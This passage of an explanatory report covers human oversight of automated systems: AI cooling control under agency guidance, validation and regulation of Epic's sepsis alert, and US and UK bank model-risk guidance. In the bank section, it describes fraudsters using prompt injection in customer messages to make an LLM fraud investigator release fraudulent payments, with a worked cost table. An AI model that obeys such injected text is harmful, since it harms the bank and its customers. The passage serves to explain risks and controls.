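The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They consider AI such as large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions. They also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices.

Google's 2018 design only partly fits this advice. It has limits, a conventional fallback and an operator override, but it acts without approval for each step. Requiring approval every five minutes would bring back the workload that made operators ask for automatic control. The guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person has to step in. As a compromise, a controller could therefore make small changes by itself and wait for approval before larger ones.

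The cloud connection is harder to reconcile with the guidance. The agencies prefer that a plant send data out to an AI system without giving the system permanent access to the plant's network. A cloud controller that sends back new settings every five minutes needs a route into that network, which an attacker could also try to use. The local check limits what an attacker could do with false instructions, and running the model on site would avoid the outside connection.

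The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing law, whereas NERC's rule on monitoring grid alarms is mandatory. But an operator can make parts of the guidance binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract. The agencies recommend asking for details of any AI in a product, notification if the supplier discovers that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action, and the right to switch AI features off.

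## A sepsis alert in hospital records

Unlike a data-centre controller, which changes the cooling by itself, a sepsis alert helps a patient only if a nurse or doctor responds to it. Hundreds of US hospitals got their alert as a feature of their patient records software. The best-studied is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI).

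### How the score works

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that sepsis occurs in about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US, and cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Treatment starts with antibiotics and fluids. Sepsis is hard to recognise in time because a fast pulse, a fever or low blood pressure can have many other causes, and doctors can often be certain only afterwards.

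Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, like many credit scores. A penalty on large weights keeps chance patterns in the training data from affecting the weights too much. The inputs are the patient's age, other illnesses, pulse, temperature, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

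The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for five days gets 480 scores. When a score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff see an alert and have to examine the patient and decide whether to order tests or start treatment.

### The Michigan test

External validation means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to build it. The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for Epic's model, which the company described to customers as highly accurate, but nobody had checked that claim independently. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it using the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

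Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 6.6%. The study used an alert threshold of 6, which Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* describes as the hospital's own choice, within the range Epic suggested. The published totals are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
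| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It fired alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and 843 of those stays involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. The probability of sepsis was 6.6% across all stays, 12% in stays with an alert and 5.4% in stays without one, so a nurse could conclude very little from the absence of an alert.

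These figures depend on the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate stays with sepsis from those without it across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63.

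The AUC of 0.63 does not measure the share of patients the model was right about. At the threshold of 6, it was right about 80% of stays. A model that never gives an alert would be right about 93% of stays, but it would be useless because it would miss every case of sepsis.

Based on the published counts, staff who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would see about eight patients for each one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 for this approach, which does not match those counts. It also reports that staff who re-evaluated patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would need 109 evaluations per case.

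An alert is most valuable when doctors would otherwise have been late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics within three hours of its onset. They were 7% of all sepsis cases, although Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* incorrectly describes them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed were treated in time, which leaves about 684 who were not. The model therefore flagged 183 of roughly 867 patients who were treated late, or 21%, compared with about 39% of those treated in time.

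### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the study used a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

As Epic says, a hospital can trade sensitivity for precision by raising the alert threshold. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) reported Epic's own results, with a precision of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. But raising the threshold in Michigan could only have lowered a sensitivity that was already 33%, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The alerts could have helped the 183 patients, but there were about 38 alerted patients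 for each of them.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. He also argued that Epic deserved closer scrutiny because it both develops models and controls the software hospitals use to get them.

### Learning from the doctor's suspicion

Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection.

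Suppose a model's only input is whether anyone has ordered antibiotics. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics for 90 of them and for 90 of the other 900. If a hospital evaluates the model after these orders, the model catches 90% of sepsis cases and correctly clears 90% of the other patients. Its AUC is 0.90, even though it gives doctors no new information. Before the orders, every patient has the same score, and the AUC is 0.5.

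The first Epic model had more inputs than this but had the same weakness. Dutta and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when only predictions made before treatment counted. EHRIntelligence describes another study in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher, more accurate thresholds.

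A late alert can still help if the first doctor's suspicion of sepsis did not lead to treatment. But a hospital that buys an early warning system expects the warning to come before doctors act. A test of this has to exclude every score calculated after they began to act.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, as Visa's fraud system does. Each hospital can train the model on its own past patients, so two hospitals with the same product can have different models, and a good result at one is only indirect evidence of how well the product works at the other.

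Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it at four health systems with a total of 227,091 patient visits. For each system they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
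| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians first acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one everywhere. At the same sensitivity as the new model, the old model's precision was 7% to 14%. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

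The thresholds are the best reason to test a model where it will be used. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. The model also did worse at the two systems made up only of large specialist centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the earlier model, which did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

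The last row matters too because the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, following Epic's advice to hospitals to ignore scores in that situation. In Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases, and 60% of those is only 42% of all cases.

Staff at the four systems were seeing the alerts during the study, which could have made the model look more accurate. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a patient with a mild infection, the alert may have counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. The definition also left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, just as a bank's records leave out fraud that no customer reports.

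Dutta and colleagues avoided the first problem by running a silent test at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. From March to August 2024, the new model scored patients in 198,494 hospital visits, but clinicians did not see the scores. The AUC was 0.89, and precision was 20% at 60% sensitivity, so the results from the four live systems were probably not much inflated.

The silent test also compared three common definitions of sepsis. The last column of the table averages the model's precision over all levels of sensitivity:

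| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 24% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 16% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 11% |

The patients and scores are the same in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.94 or the 24%, although no single definition gives both. Precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

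The new model seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC hardly changed when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But it fell to 0.75 under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis. Restricting the scores also changes which patients remain in the analysis, so the drop may exaggerate the model's dependence on those suspicions.

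All these AUCs treat a whole hospital visit as one case, which favors the models. A patient who scores high on Monday and develops sepsis on Friday counts as a success, even if the nurse who responded on Monday found nothing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. In the four-system study, only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

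Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Do alerts save lives?

Accuracy does not show whether patients benefit, because staff may not read a good model's alerts, and even a mediocre model can prompt busy staff to check a patient again.

The most encouraging large studies concern a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a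 clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients.

Clinicians also responded to TREWS unusually often. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), a companion paper by Henry and colleagues, reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Among patients with sepsis, prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier.

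However, nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 flagged patients have clear signs of sepsis and a mortality of 10%, while the other 300 have confusing signs and a mortality of 25%. Suppose also that doctors promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 30% of the confusing ones, and that prompt confirmation has no effect on mortality.

| | Clear signs | Confusing signs | Expected deaths | Mortality |
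|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 560 | 90 | 78.5 | 12% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 140 | 210 | 66.5 | 19% |

The apparent benefit of seven points comes entirely from which patients the doctors confirmed. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences such as vital signs and laboratory results, which removes part of this problem. They could not adjust for what a doctor saw at the bedside but did not record, or for how busy the ward was. They also compared only patients with alerts, so the comparison can't show how the same patients would have done in a hospital without TREWS.

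These two studies, though observational, show that an alert can reach clinicians before treatment starts, that most clinicians will look at it, and that a quick response was associated with better outcomes in thousands of patients. A useless alert would be less likely to produce all three results.

The evidence that Epic's own model saves lives is weaker. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests it, in which Cull and colleagues (2023) found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert was introduced. But that study identified patients by billing codes, so the death rate could fall because staff recorded more mild cases. For example, a hospital might record 100 cases with 20 deaths before the alert. If its more watchful staff then record the same number of serious cases and deaths, plus 40 mild cases with one death, mortality falls from 20% to 15% even though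 the alert saved no one.

A randomised trial avoids these problems. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth to usual care or to usual care plus a warning flag and a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the flagged group and 3.0 hours in the usual care group. Patients in the flagged group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and took place in one emergency department, and the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the model. Randomising whole wards or hospitals would show whether the benefit holds elsewhere.

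### When software counts as a medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In December 2016, Congress excluded decision support from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
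3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The FDA issued guidance on how it interprets these conditions in 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. The new version, reissued on 29 January, is final (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency, unusually, did not ask for public comment first.

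The main relaxation applies to software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA considers such software to fail the third condition, but no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, it would not enforce them against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will still regulate it.

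The FDA regulates sepsis alerts as devices. The device functions listed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation from March, include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. Such software fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because it supports a time-critical decision. In 2022 the FDA considered urgency under the third condition, but it now does so under the fourth.

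This description closely matches Epic's alert, but the FDA names no product in its example and the guidance is not binding, so the legal status of Epic's model is not settled by it. The FDA has authorised at least one other sepsis prediction tool as a device, so developers can get such software authorised.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes critics' argument that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions that Congress never wrote. The critics are right that the law does not mention urgency. But the fourth condition requires that a professional be able to review a recommendation, and a review takes time. The FDA's reading is therefore reasonable, and moving urgency to the fourth condition gives that reading a stronger legal basis.

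### Model cards and the proposal to drop them

Separate rules cover what hospitals can find out about a model. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies records software, and its HTI-1 rule gave developers until 31 December 2024 to provide facts about the predictive tools they supply as part of that software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these facts include the tool's developer and funding, its intended use, unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to access a plain-language version of this information from within the software.

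ONC calls this a model card. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the card to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal to drop the requirement.

That proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, revise seven, and end the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* says the change would apply as soon as a final rule takes effect. ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule in late August 2026, so the HTI-1 requirements stay in place until it is final.

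Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The people who choose and configure the software could use a model card, even if a nurse with a sick patient may well never open one. A card stating that Epic's first model was trained on billing codes and the time doctors intervened would have given a hospital good reason to test the model before 2021.

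A card does not replace that test, because much of it consists of the developer's own results, and the Michigan study showed that these can be a poor guide to how a model performs at another hospital. Epic says its customers have complete transparency into its model, and they can read a detailed description of the second version. If ONC drops the requirement, however, hospitals will depend on each vendor's willingness to provide this information.

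### Can a clinician check the alert?

The fourth legal condition depends on professionals being able to form their own judgment. To make this possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, the data used to develop the model and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and identify what is unknown.

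Someone preparing for tomorrow's clinic has time to read all this. A nurse who gets an alert at three in the morning can check whether the pulse and laboratory results are correct, but she can't recalculate hundreds of decision trees or judge whether a validation study applies to her ward. Her best independent evidence comes from the patient. She can look for signs of infection, measure the blood pressure again and call a doctor.

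The time staff spend evaluating alerts depends heavily on how the hospital uses them. At the old threshold in Michigan, about 22 patients a day triggered a first alert, and fewer than three of them had sepsis. If each evaluation takes ten minutes, staff spend about 80 minutes per case found, which a large hospital might well accept. If they re-evaluate patients at every high score to find sepsis in the next four hours, the 109 evaluations needed per case take about 18 hours.

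Staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. At a precision of 12%, a nurse has about a 28% chance of seeing ten alerts in a row with no case of sepsis, assuming that the alerts are independent. The nurse might then make the understandable mistake of closing the eleventh unread. The better model does not remove the problem, since in the silent test in Massachusetts it flagged 21% of visits, or about 28 a day per hospital, at the threshold that best balanced its errors.

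Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it can't make the remaining ones more accurate. They also suggest having a bedside nurse screen flagged patients, or discussing them at team meetings. A list for the morning meeting gives staff more time to think than a pop-up alert, but it may come too late for a patient who deteriorates overnight.

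Automation bias is the opposite problem from alert fatigue, because clinicians rely on the system too much. The FDA distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice came, and expects both to become more common when a decision is urgent. The second error is especially dangerous with a model that misses two thirds of cases. It resembles what happened at FirstEnergy in 2003, when operators assumed the grid was fine because no alarms sounded.

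Explaining a recommendation may do less to prevent this than the fourth condition assumes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

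The clinicians were judging written cases, with no patient to examine and no alarm sounding, so the result may not carry over exactly to a ward. But even with an explanation, they mostly failed to notice that the model was wrong. A hospital can find such errors more easily because it can compare thousands of alerts with what happened to the patients. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to do this, much as supervisors expect banks to validate their models. Yet hospitals commonly use sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, so nurses have to judge each alert without knowing how often earlier alerts were right.

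## How bank supervisors oversee models

Since 2011, US supervisors have asked banks to test models locally, even models they buy. Many hospitals skip this kind of test. Whether the supervisors' guidance covers a model depends on what the model does, so a bank's fraud score can be covered even if it isn't AI. Logistic regression, whose status under the EU AI Act is unclear, was plainly a model under the 2011 guidance.

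The supervisors replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new version is looser and leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself.

### One fraud model under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2011), in April 2011. It is better known as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to data to produce quantitative estimates. In the cover letter, the Federal Reserve divided model risk management into three areas: development and use, validation, and governance.

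Suppose a bank buys a fraud score from a vendor that trained it on payments from 200 other banks. The bank first enters the score in its model inventory, a list of all its models. The entry records the score's purpose, its inputs and known weaknesses, the version in use, who is responsible for it and when someone last validated it. This record can prevent mistakes. If another department starts using the score to decide which accounts to freeze, the inventory shows that nobody tested it for that purpose.

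A bank that buys a model from a vendor has to ask which payments the vendor used to develop it, how the vendor labelled fraud, and what it did with payments that banks had declined. In 2011 the agencies accepted that a vendor may keep its code secret, but they still expected the bank to validate the product and document its own choices, such as the threshold.

A model's validators should be people who neither built it nor depend on it for their work. They check that its design makes sense and test it on the bank's own past payments. Suppose the vendor reports that the model catches 80% of frauds and flags 0.5% of good payments. The bank's validators run it on a million past payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. It catches 650 frauds and flags 11,988 good payments, or 1.2%. About 5% of the payments it flags are fraudulent, compared with 14% at the vendor's reported rates. The vendor may still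 have reported its results honestly, because this bank might have many customers who travel or send money abroad.

The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. A junior analyst who finds a problem with a model but can't stop its launch doesn't provide effective challenge.

Once the model is running, the bank compares its scores with what happened. Fraud reports arrive late, so many banks also check whether the distribution of scores is changing. A common measure is the population stability index:

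PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of payments that fell into a score band when the bank validated the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 90%, 9% and 1% of payments at validation, and hold 85%, 12% and 3% today. The index is about 0.03, and banks commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable. But if the bank declines every payment in the high band, the share of payments it declines has tripled, so it should monitor the number of declines separately.

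The bank's governance policies should name the person who can act on such a finding by raising the threshold or switching the model off. Internal auditors check that people follow these policies. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and to plan for losing a vendor's model, for example if the vendor went out of business.

### What changed in April 2026

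The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, issued the replacement on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. Most of the steps in the fraud example remain, but banks have more freedom to decide how far to take them.

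The agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies do not define it. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A fraud score built from hundreds of decision trees clearly qualifies. A logistic regression with six inputs probably does too, but a bank could now argue that it isn't complex.

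Bank of America's filter for benefit cards, which froze thousands of accounts, would probably fall outside the definition because it was a set of fixed rules. It might well have fallen outside the 2011 definition too, since it produced a yes or no rather than an estimate.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They expect it to be relevant to smaller banks only if those banks rely heavily on complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks in its district that the Federal Reserve wanted all the banks it supervised to apply the 2011 guidance as appropriate to their size and use of models.

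A large bank also has more choice about which models to examine closely. It rates each one by its inherent risk, which grows with complexity and poor data, and by its materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business it affects. A fraud score that screens every card payment is probably material. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes. The bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent, it may start earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on the model's use.

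The treatment of vendor models has changed less. A bank should still understand a purchased model's design, data and performance, have someone validate it, and compare its outputs with outcomes. The agencies acknowledge that the vendor may not hand over code or data.

The largest change concerns enforcement. The agencies state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not complying with the guidance. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. An examiner who finds that a bank hasn't validated the fraud model can't criticize the bank for that alone. She would have to show that the missing validation broke a law or made the bank's practices unsafe, which is much easier after customers have been harmed.

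The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 interagency statement on how the general guidance applied to banks' anti-money-laundering software. The new guidance still covers anti-money-laundering models that meet its definition of a model, and the agencies generally consider models that serve regulatory requirements riskier. But much of this software runs on fixed rules, such as an alert for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, and the guidance may no longer cover those rules.

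The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not define either term, which could matter for fraud detection. Visa's TransactionGPT, for example, scores transactions and can also generate sequences of future payments. A bank that replaced its decision trees with such a model could argue that its fraud score was now generative AI and no longer covered by the guidance, even though the score would do the same job and be harder to check.

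### Adding a language model to a fraud score

The April guidance covers a bank's conventional fraud score but not a system based on a large language model that the bank adds to investigate flagged cases. Such a system might read the customer's messages and payment history in each case, then either release the payment or keep it on hold.

In the earlier example of a million card payments, the score flagged 800 frauds and 4,995 good payments. Suppose the investigator correctly releases 90% of the good payments and wrongly releases 10% of the frauds:

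| | Score alone | With investigator | With investigator that fraudsters can fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 800 | 720 | 400 |
| Good payments stopped | 4,995 | about 500 | about 500 |
| Precision | 14% | 59% | 44% |
| Total cost | 44,975 | about 30,500 | about 62,500 |

The costs are again 100 for a missed fraud and 5 for a wrong block. At first the investigator is a clear improvement, because it spares about 4,500 honest customers a wrong block and misses only 80 more frauds. In the last column, fraudsters have learned what to write in a message to get a payment released, which is called prompt injection, and the investigator lets half of the frauds through. The bank would do better without the investigator once it releases more than about 28% of the frauds it sees.

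The bank could follow the guidance on the fraud score perfectly and miss that it now stops only 40% of frauds. The score still flags 80% of frauds in every test, so the bank would find this problem only by testing the whole process, from the first score to the final release.

The investigator can also damage the score. If the bank retrains the score using the investigator's conclusions as labels, any fraud the investigator wrongly released will be labelled an honest payment. The agencies expect banks to check the quality of a model's data and to consider how their models depend on each other, so a careful bank would have to examine the investigator's output even though the investigator is outside the guidance.

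A language model also needs more than one test run because it can give different answers to the same case, and the vendor may change it without the bank doing anything. If it wrongly releases a particular fraudulent payment in one run out of ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the error. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, notes the OCC's view that validation at one point in time may not be enough for such systems. The bank could run each test case many times, repeat the tests after every update, and have people recheck a random sample of the payments that the investigator released.

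### The OCC's framework for examiners

In April the agencies promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request lets agencies collect evidence and opinions before they write any rules. Reuters still described it as a plan in June (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC published its own request that month, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

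The OCC was the first to issue guidance on the excluded tools. On 4 November it published a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an October executive order under which federal agencies now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't change how the rules treat the bank's fraud score, because they define a model by what the software does and the definition uses neither term.

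The OCC (2026) wants examiners to judge a system less by its technical sophistication than by the possible consequences of its mistakes, how much it can do by itself and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under this approach, the OCC would look at some fixed rules that the April definition of a model leaves out, at least when those rules control an agent.

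The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes four illustrative risk tiers in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). They range from tools that people fully control to largely autonomous systems with a high impact on customers or the bank's finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below. Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to pay close attention to systems that, like the investigator in the example, release fraud holds.

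For such systems, the OCC suggests narrow permissions, limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time, a way to shut it down and a tested fallback. It also considers human approval of little use if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. The HMRC staff who checked child benefit cases lacked at least one of these.

Banks do not have to follow the OCC's framework. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC often writes that a bank "may" or "could" do something. Mayer Brown also calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. A state-chartered bank with the same investigator answers to the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, and neither has published an equivalent.

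### Proportionality and its critics

The agencies' main argument for the April guidance is that a model that is dangerous at one bank may be harmless at another, and that a bank with simple operations shouldn't need the same procedures as one with hundreds of models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

Small banks also get less information from validation. Suppose a bank has only 20 known frauds in its records and the vendor's model catches 13 of them, or 65%, the same share as at the large bank in the earlier example. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would still catch 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out 80%. A small bank could spend a lot on consultants and still not know whether the vendor's claim was true. Pooling test results from many small customers of the same vendor would help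 far more.

The case for excluding generative AI from the guidance is that detailed guidance on a fast-changing technology soon goes out of date. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. According to Reuters, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were already asking banks about their AI vendors, human oversight and kill switches in routine examinations.

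Critics think this leaves banks to solve the hardest problems alone. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI agents themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts that banks must still manage the risk, but warns that criminals have adopted AI faster than traditional governance can follow. In October, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

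The critics of the exclusion have the better argument, because the agencies could have left technical tests for language models undecided and still applied the basic steps to them. Banks can list a system, name someone responsible for it and compare its decisions with what happened just as well for a language model as for a regression. The OCC's framework covers much of this for national banks, but it came seven months later and is not binding.

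The agencies' argument is stronger for small banks, but someone still needs to ask these banks what software they run. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, an examiner can ask even a bank that reports no AI for its lists of software and vendors, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. This is a sensible way to cover software that nobody at the bank thinks of as AI.

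### The British approach

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA asks these banks to identify and classify their models, govern them, develop and use them soundly, validate them independently, and limit the damage when a model performs badly. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole programme.

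| | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that make something a model | Quantitative | Quantitative, from a complex method | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion | Banks above $30 billion | Banks with approved internal capital models |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Fixed rules | Generally outside | Mostly outside | Banks should consider similar controls if the rules are complex and important |

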